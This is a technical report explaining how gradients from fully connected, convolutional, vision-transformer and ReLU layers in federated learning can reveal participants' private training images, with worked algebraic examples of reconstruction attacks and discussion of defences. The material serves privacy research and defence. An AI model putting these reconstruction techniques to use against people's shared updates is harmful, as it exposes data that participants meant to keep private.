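# What gradients from convolutional and ReLU layers reveal about training data

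## How a gradient can reveal the data behind it

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. It is used in Google's phone keyboard, healthcare and finance. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name. In each round of training, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, and each participant uses its own data to compute a change to the model. The participants send back only these changes, which the server averages to update the model. In the simplest version, FedSGD, each change is a gradient, a list of numbers with one entry for every adjustable number in the model. Gradient inversion tries to reconstruct, from this list, the images or other records that a participant used to compute it.

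The server has every parameter of the model, because it sent the model out, and it receives the gradient. According to *SoK*, a survey of gradient leakage (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a server can also readily learn the dimensions of the data and the number of examples each participant holds. It doesn't have the examples themselves or the intermediate values the participant's device computed to produce the gradient.

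McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. In a footnote, they concede that attacks are possible, even on convolutional networks, which they thought were a harder target. Their argument is correct, but it is little reassurance when an update is computed from a single picture. One of their own test networks, for handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 parameters, so its gradient contains about two thousand times as many numbers as a 784-pixel digit image.

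Many real systems use a second version, federated averaging (FedAvg), in which each participant takes several training steps before replying. The server then receives only the accumulated change from those steps, and Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of steps grows. The algebra below assumes a single step.

### Layers, losses and gradients

A neural network computes in stages, or layers. In a fully connected layer every output has its own weight for every input. If the input is a list of numbers x (for an image, its pixel values laid out in a row), then output number j is

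z_j = W_j1 x_1 + W_j2 x_2 + … + b_j

or, for the whole layer at once, z = Wx + b. The entries of the table W are the weights, and b_j, a constant that shifts the output up or down, is the bias. The name for z is the pre-activation, because the network next applies a fixed function to it, the activation function, and passes the result on as the input of the following layer. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

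The last layer produces a prediction. The loss, L, is a number that measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient lists the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight and bias. Each derivative measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight or bias increased and the others stayed fixed. Training moves every weight and bias a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A participant usually averages the gradient over a batch of several examples before taking the step.

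Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one sweep from the end of the network to the beginning. At every layer it first finds the output signal δ_j = ∂L/∂z_j, which measures how sensitive the loss is to output j of that layer. It computes the signals of the layer before by multiplying these signals by the weights in between and by the slope of the activation function. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, gives two equations for obtaining the gradient from the signals. The derivative for a bias is the signal at its output, and the derivative for a weight is that signal times the input that the weight multiplies.

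### One input

It is easy to see why the two equations hold. Raise the weight W_jk by a tiny amount ε. Output z_j rises by ε x_k and no other output of the layer moves, so the loss changes by δ_j ε x_k. Raise the bias b_j by ε instead, and z_j rises by ε itself, so the loss changes by δ_j ε. For the whole layer,

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ and ∂L/∂b = δ.

The product δxᵀ is a table whose row j is the input x multiplied by the single number δ_j. The bias gradient, which the participant sends along with it, contains that number. An attacker therefore divides:

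x = (row j of ∂L/∂W) ÷ (entry j of ∂L/∂b), for any j with δ_j ≠ 0.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) pointed out this kind of leak in an earlier scheme for joint training. It proposed that participants encrypt their gradients in a way that still lets the server add them up.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. Let the rows of W be (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 0), the biases 0.1 and 0, and the private input x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The pre-activations come to z = (1.3, 0.7). Suppose the layer is the last one, the correct answer is (0.9, 1.2), and the loss is half the squared distance between the two. The signal is then simply the difference, δ = (0.4, −0.5). The participant computes and sends:

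- weight gradient, row 1: (0.08, 0.36, 0.20)
- weight gradient, row 2: (−0.10, −0.45, −0.25)
- bias gradient: (0.4, −0.5)

Dividing row 1 by 0.4 gives (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and dividing row 2 by −0.5 gives the same vector. Each row therefore gives the attacker a separate copy of the input, without using the weights, the label or the form of the loss. Zhu and Blaschko (2020) observe in *R-GAP* that if a participant adds noise to the gradient, the extra copies help the attacker, who can average them.

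The derivation does not depend on what comes before or after the layer. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a general proposition. If a network contains a fully connected layer with a bias, only fully connected layers come before it, and each of these layers has at least one non-zero signal, then the gradient uniquely determines the network's input. Depth does not protect the input here, because the attacker can recover the input of one layer and use it to work out the signals of the layer before.

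Zhu and Blaschko note that removing the bias disables the division, since the attacker no longer has the divisor. But each row of the weight gradient is still x times an unknown number δ_j, and not knowing the overall scale matters little for a picture. An attacker who knows that pixel values run from 0 to 1 can rescale the row to fit that range and look at it, trying the negative as well because the sign of δ_j is also unknown.

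### Several inputs

Averaging over a batch does more damage to the attack. Write x⁽ⁿ⁾ for the n-th input of the batch and δ⁽ⁿ⁾ for its signals. Both gradients are now averages over n, the common factor cancels, and the division returns

(δ_j⁽¹⁾ x⁽¹⁾ + δ_j⁽²⁾ x⁽²⁾ + …) ÷ (δ_j⁽¹⁾ + δ_j⁽²⁾ + …).

This is a weighted mixture of the inputs. The mixing weights add up to one, but the attacker does not know them, and they need not be positive.

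Suppose we add a second input to the example, x⁽²⁾ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), with correct answer (1.4, −1.0). Its pre-activations are (1.5, −0.7), so its signals are (0.1, 0.3). The first row of the gradient now yields (0.32, 0.74, 0.46), which is four fifths of the first input plus one fifth of the second. If the inputs were photographs, the result would look like the first with the second faintly overlaid. The second row yields (−0.7, 2.1, 0.8), which is 2.5 times the first input minus 1.5 times the second. These are not possible pixel values. They arise because the signals in that row have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which makes the divisor small.

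Even in a batch, the division is exact if only one input has a non-zero signal at output j, because the others drop out of both sums. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a natural leak of fully connected layers with ReLU activations, and several attacks try to cause it. Otherwise, the attacker has to separate the mixed inputs and may do so wrongly without noticing. According to *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026), existing attacks have no intrinsic way to certify that a reconstruction is correct. A person can judge whether a reconstructed picture looks plausible, but cannot check a row of numbers from a table this way.

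### Two kinds of server and two kinds of attack

What an attacking server can do depends on what it is allowed to change. A passive server, which much of the literature calls honest-but-curious, follows the training protocol and only analyses what it receives. Geiping and colleagues explicitly assume this kind of server. Their attacker may store and process each participant's update separately, but may not change the architecture or send out false weights. They remark that the attack becomes nearly trivial under weaker constraints.

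A malicious server alters the weights or architecture it sends out so that the returned gradients reveal more. For instance, it can place a very large fully connected layer at the front of the model, where the division applies directly to the images. Du and colleagues call the assumption of a malicious server excessive because participants could easily notice such a model. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach the same conclusion after their own experiments. However, the ability to notice an altered model offers little protection if nobody checks. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate survey of 107 publications, argue that recent attacks rely on modifications that are hard to detect. They also find that participants lack defences against stealthy manipulation of the model.

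The attacks fall into two broad families. In the first, the attacker writes down equations for what the gradient implies about the input, as in the division above, and solves them directly. The result is exact if there are enough independent equations; otherwise, the algebra shows what information is missing.

Gradient matching, the second family, replaces algebra with search. The attacker makes up a dummy input x′, usually random noise, and a dummy label y′, runs them through the same model and compares the resulting gradient with the observed one. The attacker then adjusts the dummy to reduce the difference, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In symbols, the search is for the x′ and y′ that minimise

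D(∇L(x′, y′), ∇L(x, y)) + α R(x′)

where ∇L(x, y) is the observed gradient and D measures the distance between two gradients, either as the ordinary Euclidean distance or by the angle between them. The term R penalises dummies that do not look like natural images, for example those in which neighbouring pixels differ too much, and α sets how much this penalty counts. Many attackers work out the label beforehand, which makes the search easier. The method applies to almost any architecture, but it may settle on a wrong image, and it gives little insight into which part of the gradient gave the data away. Researchers have since extended gradient inversion to large batches, to leakage that builds up over several rounds and to language models, according to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026).

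### Measuring how close a reconstruction comes

Division returns the input exactly, up to rounding. Most attacks return something approximate, and then the question is how approximate. The plainest measure is the mean squared error, or MSE: subtract the two images pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels,

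PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Higher is closer, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. With pixel values between 0 and 1, 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the full range and 40 dB to a hundredth.

Geiping and colleagues tested an older gradient-matching attack and their own on small colour photographs. The older attack averaged about 46 dB on a shallow, untrained network, an error of roughly one brightness level in 255, which is invisible to the eye. (Ordinary lossy compression of photographs typically gives between 30 and 50 dB.) On a trained, deeper network, the older attack averaged 7 dB and failed completely. Their own attack averaged 18 to 20 dB in three of its four settings, enough to recognise the subject.

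Below about 20 dB, PSNR is a poor guide to how good a reconstruction looks. In the fourth setting, a trained network, the attack of Geiping and colleagues averaged only 14 dB, against 20 dB for the same architecture untrained, but they judged the 14 dB images better-looking. PSNR treats each pixel as independent of its neighbours, so a sharp object slightly out of place lowers the score more than blur does.

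A third measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), is designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images to an image-recognition network and compare its activations instead of the pixels. They rescale the activations at each position to a standard length, weight the channels, take squared differences, average these over positions and add up the results from each layer. Identical images score 0, and lower scores mean closer matches. The score depends on the network used, so no fixed value above zero marks a perfect copy. To test the measure, they asked people which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Pixel-wise distance agreed with people's choices 63% of the time and distances from standard recognition networks 67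 to 69%, while people agreed with one another 74% of the time.

That is an improvement, but it still measures resemblance, while privacy depends on whether people can recognise what a reconstruction shows. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) attacked 14 image classifiers, asked annotators whether they could recognise the reconstructions, and ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked. They then compared this ranking with those from the automatic measures, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LPIPS scored 0.40, and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity, scored 0.29. Carletti and colleagues likewise conclude that image-similarity measures often underestimate the risk. Although a high PSNR is good evidence that an attack worked, a low PSNR is weak evidence that it failed. This matters most when someone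 cites a low PSNR as proof that a defence works.

### From fully connected layers to image networks

Geiping and colleagues note that image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer. They usually begin with a convolution, which applies the same small block of weights at every position of the image, so even a single picture contributes to each weight's gradient many times. Zhu and Blaschko observe that the division fails for convolutions because the dimensions of the two gradients do not match. The ReLUs that follow also set many of the output signals to exactly zero, and the division cannot be done for a row whose signal is zero. This report covers what an attacker can still recover despite these obstacles.

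## What sharing a kernel does to the gradient

At each position of the image, a convolution multiplies a small block of weights, called a kernel or filter, by the values underneath, sums the products and adds a bias. Every position uses the same weights, so a filter that detects vertical edges in one corner detects them everywhere, and the layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. Sharing also means that the participant sends only one derivative for a weight that contributes to many outputs.

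### The layer as a product of two tables

Suppose the input has C channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue) and each filter covers K by K pixels in every channel. The CK² values that a filter covers at one position form a patch. The number of positions, P, depends on the image size, the stride (how many pixels the filter moves at a time) and the padding (a border of extra values that lets the filter reach the edges).

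Write each patch as a column u_p and set the P columns side by side to form a table U. Write each of the F filters as a row of a second table, W. The layer then computes

Z = WU

and adds each filter's bias along that filter's row. Row f of Z is the picture that filter f produces, and column p holds the pre-activations of all the filters at position p. Taken one column at a time, this is the formula of a fully connected layer, z_p = Wu_p + b. A convolution is therefore a small fully connected layer that processes every patch in turn.

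The gradient follows as for a fully connected layer, except that the weight W_fk now affects the output of filter f at every position. Its derivative adds up, over all positions, the output signal times the k-th value of the patch there. For the whole layer,

∇W = ΔUᵀ = δ_1 u_1ᵀ + δ_2 u_2ᵀ + … + δ_P u_Pᵀ

∇b = δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_P

where ∇W is short for ∂L/∂W, the table Δ holds the output signals in the same layout as Z, and δ_p is its column for position p.

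A fully connected layer produces a sum of the same form when it receives a batch. It adds up B products for B inputs, whereas a convolution adds up P products for a single image and BP products for B images. The convolution's gradient therefore mixes the patches from one photograph with 256 positions as a fully connected layer's gradient would mix 256 photographs. But neighbouring patches usually overlap and must have the same values at the pixels they share, which gives the attacker an advantage that a batch of unrelated photographs does not.

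### Two patches in one sum

Take a single-channel 3×3 image with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0). A 2×2 kernel with stride 1 and no padding fits in four positions. Let the output signal be 1 at the top left and bottom right and 0 at the other two.

| Position | Patch, read row by row | Signal | Contribution to ∇W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (1, 2, 0, 3) | 1 | (1, 2, 0, 3) |
| Top right | (2, 0, 3, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
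| Bottom left | (0, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Bottom right | (3, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | (3, 1, 1, 0) |
| Sum | | 2 | (4, 3, 1, 3) |

The participant sends a weight gradient with the rows (4, 3) and (1, 3), and a bias gradient of 2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (2, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5). In a fully connected layer, this division recovers the input exactly, but here it gives the average of the two patches with a non-zero signal. The attacker gets a patch-sized array that matches no part of the image.

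Suppose the attacker somehow knows all four signals. Eltaras, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *R-CONV*, write out the equations for a layer of this size and obtain one for each kernel weight. If we number the pixels from 1 to 9 along the rows, the equations here are

x_1 + x_5 = 4, x_2 + x_6 = 3, x_4 + x_8 = 1, x_5 + x_9 = 3.

Four equations are too few to determine nine pixels. The image with the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfies them. Pixels 3 and 7, in the top-right and bottom-left corners, do not appear in the equations because they lie only in patches whose signal is zero. Chen and Campbell (2022) describe this general difficulty in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*. They attribute the exact solution for a fully connected layer to the absence of weight sharing, and note that the solution for a convolution's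 input is generally not unique.

If the signal at the bottom right is −1 instead of 1, the weight gradient becomes (−2, 1, −1, 3), the first patch minus the second. The bias gradient becomes 0, so the attacker can't divide the weight gradient by it. The attacker also can no longer tell a dark image from a light one. If every pixel were brighter by the same amount and the signals stayed the same, the extra brightness would cancel in the subtraction and the gradient would not change.

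Exact cancellation is rare, but near cancellation makes the divisor very small, which can also happen in a batch. With a signal of −0.99, the division returns (−197, 101, −99, 300) for an image whose values run from 0 to 3. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) reduce this error in fully connected layers. They discard every row whose bias gradient is below 10⁻⁸ in size and weight the remaining rows by the square of the bias gradient, so the unstable rows have little influence.

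Some networks do isolate single patches. If the layer after the convolution keeps only each filter's largest output, only the position of that maximum receives a signal. For a single image, each filter's row of the gradient is then one patch multiplied by one number, and the division returns the patch exactly.

### A ceiling on the number of independent mixtures

Each row of ∇W is a mixture of patches, and the signals of one filter are the mixing weights. The rank of ∇W is the number of rows that are truly independent, meaning that no combination of the others reproduces them. The rank of a product of two tables cannot exceed any of their dimensions, so for a batch of B images

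rank(∇W) ≤ min(F, CK², BP).

In a wide fully connected layer, the batch size usually limits the rank of the gradient. Bouros and Liavas point out that an attacker can therefore often infer the batch size from the rank of a noise-free gradient. In a convolution, one image usually supplies more patches than there are filters. The layer's shape then limits the rank, so an attacker can't use the rank to infer how many images the participant used.

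*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the gradient's rank for layers without a non-linear activation, and this bound grows with the number of output positions. In the paper's measurements of two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, larger images did produce gradients of higher rank. Rank can also grow with sequence length in recurrent networks, which reuse their weights at every step, so a bottleneck of two units can produce a gradient of rank 100 over 50 steps. The paper studies how networks learn, and the effect of higher rank on privacy is unclear, because each new position may add an independent mixture of patches but certainly adds another patch to separate.

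A realistic first layer might apply 12 filters of size 5×5×3 to a 32×32 colour image, with a stride of 2 and a padding of 2. Each filter is applied at 16 × 16 = 256 positions.

- Unknown pixel values: 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072
- Unknown output signals: 12 × 256 = 3,072
- Numbers in the weight gradient: 12 × 75 = 900
- Rank of the weight gradient: at most 12

The attacker holds 12 mixtures of 256 patches and does not know the mixing weights. The number of equations differs from the rank, however. If the attacker also knew the signals, each of the 900 numbers would give a linear equation on the pixels, which Zhu and Blaschko call a gradient constraint. These 900 equations are still less than a third of the number needed. Matching the number of pixel values would take 41 filters of this size, and the equations would also have to be independent. To do better with 12 filters, an attacker needs equations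 from elsewhere, such as the rest of the network, or assumptions about what images look like.

Low rank helps attackers a great deal in fully connected layers but is of little use here. A batch of eight photographs spans at most eight of the thousands of directions in which an image can vary. An attacker who works out those directions from the gradient can discard nearly every candidate image, and Bouros and Liavas build their attack on this. But 256 patches of 75 numbers each will usually span all 75 directions, so an attacker can't rule out any candidates this way.

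### Why a convolution is not a large fully connected layer

Any convolution can be rewritten as a fully connected layer, by stacking shifted copies of the kernel into one large table. For the small example, with kernel weights w_1 to w_4, the table is

| Output | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | x_5 | x_6 | x_7 | x_8 | x_9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | w_1 | w_2 | 0 | w_3 | w_4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
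| Top right | 0 | w_1 | w_2 | 0 | w_3 | w_4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | w_1 | w_2 | 0 | w_3 | w_4 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w_1 | w_2 | 0 | w_3 | w_4 |

In *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020) use this conversion to extend their analysis of fully connected layers to convolutions. They count one equation for each input-output pair, which gives 36 for this table. That count would be right if the layer were fully connected. The gradient would then have 36 entries, and its first row would be the top-left signal times the whole image. Since that signal is 1, the attacker could read all nine pixels from that row.

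But the participant sends one derivative for each of the kernel's four weights, not those 36 numbers. Twenty entries of the table are zeros that training does not adjust. The other sixteen are copies of the four weights, and the derivative for a weight is the sum of the derivatives for its copies. For w_1 this is 1·x_1 + 0·x_2 + 0·x_4 + 1·x_5 = 4, the first entry of the gradient above. The four outputs also share one bias, so the attacker gets only the sum of their signals.

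Zhu and Blaschko objected that a convolutional network yields only aggregated gradients, so it provides far fewer valid equations than the fully connected network it converts to, and conclusions about one do not carry over to the other. The layer with 12 filters has 3,072 inputs and 3,072 outputs, which make more than nine million input-output pairs, but its actual gradient contains only 900 numbers.

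The conversion itself is sound. Zhu and Blaschko use the same large table for the forward pass, where each pre-activation the attacker knows gives its own equation on the input. But it is a mistake to assume that the attacker also has the gradient of the large table.

### Images that differ only in position

The gradient of a shared kernel is a sum over image patches, each multiplied by its backpropagated signal, so the order of the patches does not matter. If two images contain the same patches in different places, and each patch keeps its signal, their kernel gradients are identical. In one kind of network, this holds for every shift of an image.

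The network needs three properties. Its padding is circular, which means that a filter leaving the image on the right continues on the left, as if the picture were wrapped around a ring. Its stride is 1 throughout. And after the last convolution it applies global pooling, which reduces each channel to a single number, its average or maximum over all positions. Shifting the image, with whatever leaves on one side re-entering on the other, then only rearranges the patches. In symbols, U becomes UΠ, where Π is a table that reorders columns. The pre-activations become WUΠ = ZΠ, the same numbers in the new order, and the same is true of every later convolution. Pooling ignores the order, so the prediction and the loss stay the same, and backpropagation returns the old signals in the new order, ΔΠ. The gradient is

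(ΔΠ)(UΠ)ᵀ = ΔΠΠᵀUᵀ = ΔUᵀ,

because reordering columns and then undoing it changes nothing.

When a kernel is shared across positions, shifting the input can leave the kernel's gradient unchanged. Suppose four pixels on a ring, (1, 3, 0, 2), pass through the kernel (1, −1), a ReLU and an average over the four positions. The patches are (1, 3), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), with pre-activations −2, 3, −2 and 1. If the loss has a derivative of 4 with respect to the average, its derivative with respect to each ReLU output is 1. The ReLU passes nothing back where the pre-activation is negative, so the derivatives with respect to the pre-activations are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The kernel's gradient is the sum of the patches weighted by these derivatives, which is (3, 0) + (2, 1) = (5, 1). If the pixels shift by one place to (2, 1, 3, 0), the derivatives become 1, 0, 1 and 0. The same two patches are summed,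 so the gradient is again (5, 1).

A 32×32 image has 1,024 such shifts, and no attack can identify the right one from the gradient alone, regardless of computing power. The image's content is still visible, and a person can often find the seam in a wrapped-around reconstruction and shift the picture back into place.

Few real networks meet all three conditions. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls it a misconception that the feature maps of modern convolutional networks shift one-to-one with the input. A layer with stride 2 uses only every other patch in each direction, so shifting the image by one pixel changes which patches the layer uses. If one layer has stride 2 and the others have stride 1, only shifts by an even number of pixels in each direction are sure to leave the gradient unchanged. The 32×32 image has 256 such shifts.

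Zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros, breaks the symmetry at the edges. With a 5×5 kernel and stride 1, the sliding kernel multiplies an interior pixel by all 25 weights of its channel but a corner pixel by only nine, so the corner pixel contributes to only nine of the 25 derivatives. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a tiny network can use this asymmetry. They pasted an identical patch into the top left or the bottom right of an image, and a network with a single zero-padded convolution, one 5×5 kernel and global pooling learned to distinguish the two positions perfectly.

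In deep networks the effect spreads inwards from the border, because each further layer draws on a wider area. Kayhan and van Gemert found that ResNet-18 could still classify the location of an object 128 pixels from the nearest edge, and no point in a standard 224-pixel photograph is more than 112 pixels from an edge. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that position information survives global pooling because networks encode it in the channels, which pooling keeps separate. These experiments measured predictions and activations, but the gradient depends on both, so position can affect it too.

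Using a fully connected head (one or more fully connected layers after the last convolution) instead of global pooling breaks the symmetry, even with circular padding. The head has separate weights for each location, so a shifted image generally produces a different prediction and different signals. With a single image, the head also reveals locations directly, because the division recovers its input, which lists the activations in order of position.

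Geiping and colleagues tested the role of padding by attacking two networks, a conventional one with zero padding and one with circular padding that is provably invariant to shifts. They recovered a fairly good image from the conventional network. In the image recovered from the other network, the object was split apart and its original location was impossible to determine, as the algebra predicts. They concluded that zero padding is a privacy risk, though they illustrated the comparison with a single pair of reconstructions.

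Geiping and colleagues also saw objects move in reconstructions from a trained ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Few objects kept their original position, and a snake and a gecko each appeared twice. The exact symmetry cannot explain this, because ResNets use strides larger than 1 and normally zero padding. They attribute it to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. A network trained this way learns to respond similarly wherever an object appears, so its gradients still differ between positions, but by less.

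### Position embeddings, which patches do not share

Vision transformers show how much depends on the sum over positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, usually without overlap, and converts each patch into a list of c numbers with one shared linear map. Its main component, attention, then combines information from all the patches, again with shared weights. Attention ignores the order of the patches, so the network first adds a position embedding to each one, which is a list of c numbers specific to one place in the image. In many designs the network learns these numbers as weights, so the gradient that the participant sends includes their derivatives.

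Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, showed that this exposes what a convolution's sum hides. Let e_p be the embedding for position p and v_p the list that results from adding it to the converted patch. Raising an entry of e_p by ε raises the same entry of v_p by ε and affects no other patch. Therefore

∂L/∂e_p = ∂L/∂v_p.

For a single image, the attacker receives the signal of every patch separately.

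Knowing these signals is enough to solve for the patches if the lists v_p feed directly into an attention layer. Put them side by side as the columns of a table V, and their signals as the columns of a table D. The attention layer multiplies V by three weight tables, W_1, W_2 and W_3. The gradient of each is a sum over patches, ∇W_i = Δ_i Vᵀ, just as in a convolution, and backpropagation gives D = W_1ᵀΔ_1 + W_2ᵀΔ_2 + W_3ᵀΔ_3. Multiplying both sides by Vᵀ removes the unknown Δ_i:

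DVᵀ = W_1ᵀ∇W_1 + W_2ᵀ∇W_2 + W_3ᵀ∇W_3.

The attacker knows everything on the right and knows D from the position embeddings, so only V is unknown. There are c² equations for cP unknowns, which is enough when c is at least P and the columns of D are independent. A standard vision transformer has c = 768, and P = 196 for a 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares. The attacker solves for V, subtracts the embeddings and inverts the linear map to get the pixels. The convolution with 12 filters has an equation of the same form, ΔUᵀ = ∇W, but the attacker does not know Δ, and 12 is far smaller than 256.

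On a network built this way, Lu and colleagues obtained reconstructions almost indistinguishable from the originals. The image was well protected only when they made c much smaller, for example half the number of patches, and they doubt that so narrow a network could be accurate. However, the usual design rescales the numbers before attention and adds a connection that bypasses it, so the exact solution no longer applies. For this design they used gradient matching with an extra term that compares the derivatives of the position embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 photographs, the reconstructions had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.99 out of 1. On the larger photographs of ImageNet the average was only 0.10, which is a poor match but was the best of the attacks they compared.

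The exact solution also fails for batches. Each position has its own embedding, but all the images share it, so its derivatives add up over the batch, and the attack returned a single unrecognisable pattern.

As a defence, Lu and colleagues propose keeping position embeddings fixed during training or not sending their derivatives. Without these derivatives, gradient matching produced images that looked nothing like the originals, although their gradients matched. In the test network for handwritten digits, the defence withheld 6,528 of about 7.1 million derivatives. To check that the attack hadn't failed just because it had fewer derivatives to match, they instead withheld those of an entire layer, about 590,000, and the attack still worked.

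## What ReLU's zeros do to the gradient

In the 3×3 example, two of the four patches have a signal of zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. In a real network, such zeros usually come from the ReLU after the layer.

### Where the zeros appear

Let a = max(0, z) be the output of the ReLU and g = ∂L/∂a the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. If z_j is positive, the unit is on: a small change in z_j changes a_j by the same amount, so δ_j = g_j. If z_j is negative, the unit is off. A small change in z_j leaves a_j at zero and does not affect the loss, so δ_j = 0. Together,

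δ_j = g_j m_j, where m_j = 1 if z_j > 0 and m_j = 0 otherwise.

The list m of ones and zeros is the layer's mask. The masks of all the layers make up the input's activation pattern. *Theory-Oriented Deep Leakage from Gradients via Linear Equation Solver* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares this pattern to a fingerprint.

A ReLU after a layer puts zeros in δ, and a ReLU before it puts zeros in the layer's input x. The weight gradient δxᵀ has one row per output and one column per input, so the ReLU after the layer zeroes rows and the ReLU before it zeroes columns. *SPEAR* (2024), which describes an attack on batches of inputs, notes that the middle layers of a fully connected network have zeros of both kinds. In the first layer only rows are zeroed, because its input is the image itself, and in the last layer only columns are zeroed, because no ReLU follows it.

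A batch's gradient adds up the contributions from each input, so a unit's row is entirely zero only if the unit is off for every input, barring an exact cancellation. In a convolution, a filter's row is entirely zero only if the filter is off at every position of every image.

### How common the zeros are

A new network starts with random weights centred on zero, so about half of its pre-activations are negative, and the mask is zero for those. *SparseTrain* (2019) uses these zeros to speed up training, both in the activations on the forward pass and in the signals on the backward pass. *SPEAR* and its successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), use them to separate the inputs of a batch.

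The proportion of zeros changes during training. Most measurements come from engineers who counted zeros in the activations to save memory or computation. Their counts also apply to the mask, since a ReLU's slope is zero wherever its output is zero. In *Compressing DMA Engine*, Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017) followed six convolutional networks through training on ImageNet. In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, the share of active units stayed within two percentage points of 50% throughout. In the other layers, it fell sharply at first and slowly recovered as accuracy improved. Layers near the output had more zeros than early ones, and fully connected layers had the most. On average, 62% of activations were zero across the six networks and the whole of training. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) gives a range of 50% to 95%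 zeros, with many layers above 70%.

Activations are much sparser in trained transformers. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of active units in the language model T5-Base fell from about 50% at initialisation to an average of 2.7% after training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that the drop came early in training, beginning in the last layer and moving down through the network. ResNets stayed denser in Li and colleagues' tests, with more than 10% of units active in every layer.

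Few of these units are permanently off. In the T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined, every unit was active for some input, and 99% were active more than 1% of the time. A blank row in the gradient of a trained network therefore usually means the batch happened not to activate the unit. If a unit is on for 1% of inputs, a batch of 20 independent inputs leaves its row blank about 82% of the time.

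The share of zeros does not show whether different inputs switch off different units. In the later layers of *SPEAR*'s untrained test network, the biases dominated the pre-activations, so all the inputs had nearly the same pattern of zeros, which did little to distinguish them. Recovering the fifth layer's inputs took 70 minutes per batch, compared with 2.3 minutes for the first layer's. After 5,000 training steps, recovering the fifth layer's inputs took less than a minute.

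Zeros can also persist under federated averaging, where the server sees only the sum of several steps. The weights change little from one step to the next, so the same input tends to leave the same units off. *SPEAR*, which depends on these zeros, recovered the data from 90% of updates that each combined 50 steps.

### What the attacker loses

Suppose the filter in the 3×3 example has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no bias. It subtracts the bottom-left pixel of each patch from the top-left one. For the image with rows (1, 2, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 0), the pre-activations are 1, −1, −2 and 2, and the ReLU outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 2. If g is 1 at every position, the mask gives the signals 1, 0, 0 and 1 used earlier.

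Suppose the attacker has learned the four outputs. The output of 2 at the bottom right gives an equation, x_5 − x_8 = 2. The zero at the bottom left gives only an inequality, x_4 − x_7 ≤ 0, so pixel 7 is at least as bright as pixel 4. No other patch contains pixel 7. Changing it from 2 to 1 or 3 leaves this filter's outputs and gradient unchanged, so the attacker cannot determine its value from them.

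Zhu and Blaschko call each equation of this kind a weight constraint and note that every zero removes one. Losing these constraints can determine whether an exact solution exists. The layer with 12 filters described earlier has 3,072 unknown pixel values. An attacker who knew all its pre-activations and signals would have 3,072 weight constraints and 900 gradient constraints, which is more than enough if they are independent. If the ReLU zeroes half the outputs, 1,536 weight constraints remain, and the new total of 2,436 constraints is 636 too few.

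The inequalities restrict the image but don't determine it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that all inputs with the same activation pattern form one convex region, on which the network computes a single linear function. Even an attacker who knows the whole pattern can therefore only place the input somewhere in that region. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, on a plane through the origin and two training images. The count started at about half the square of the number of units and changed little during training. For 60 units, that is about 1,800 regions, compared with about 10¹⁸ conceivable activation patterns.

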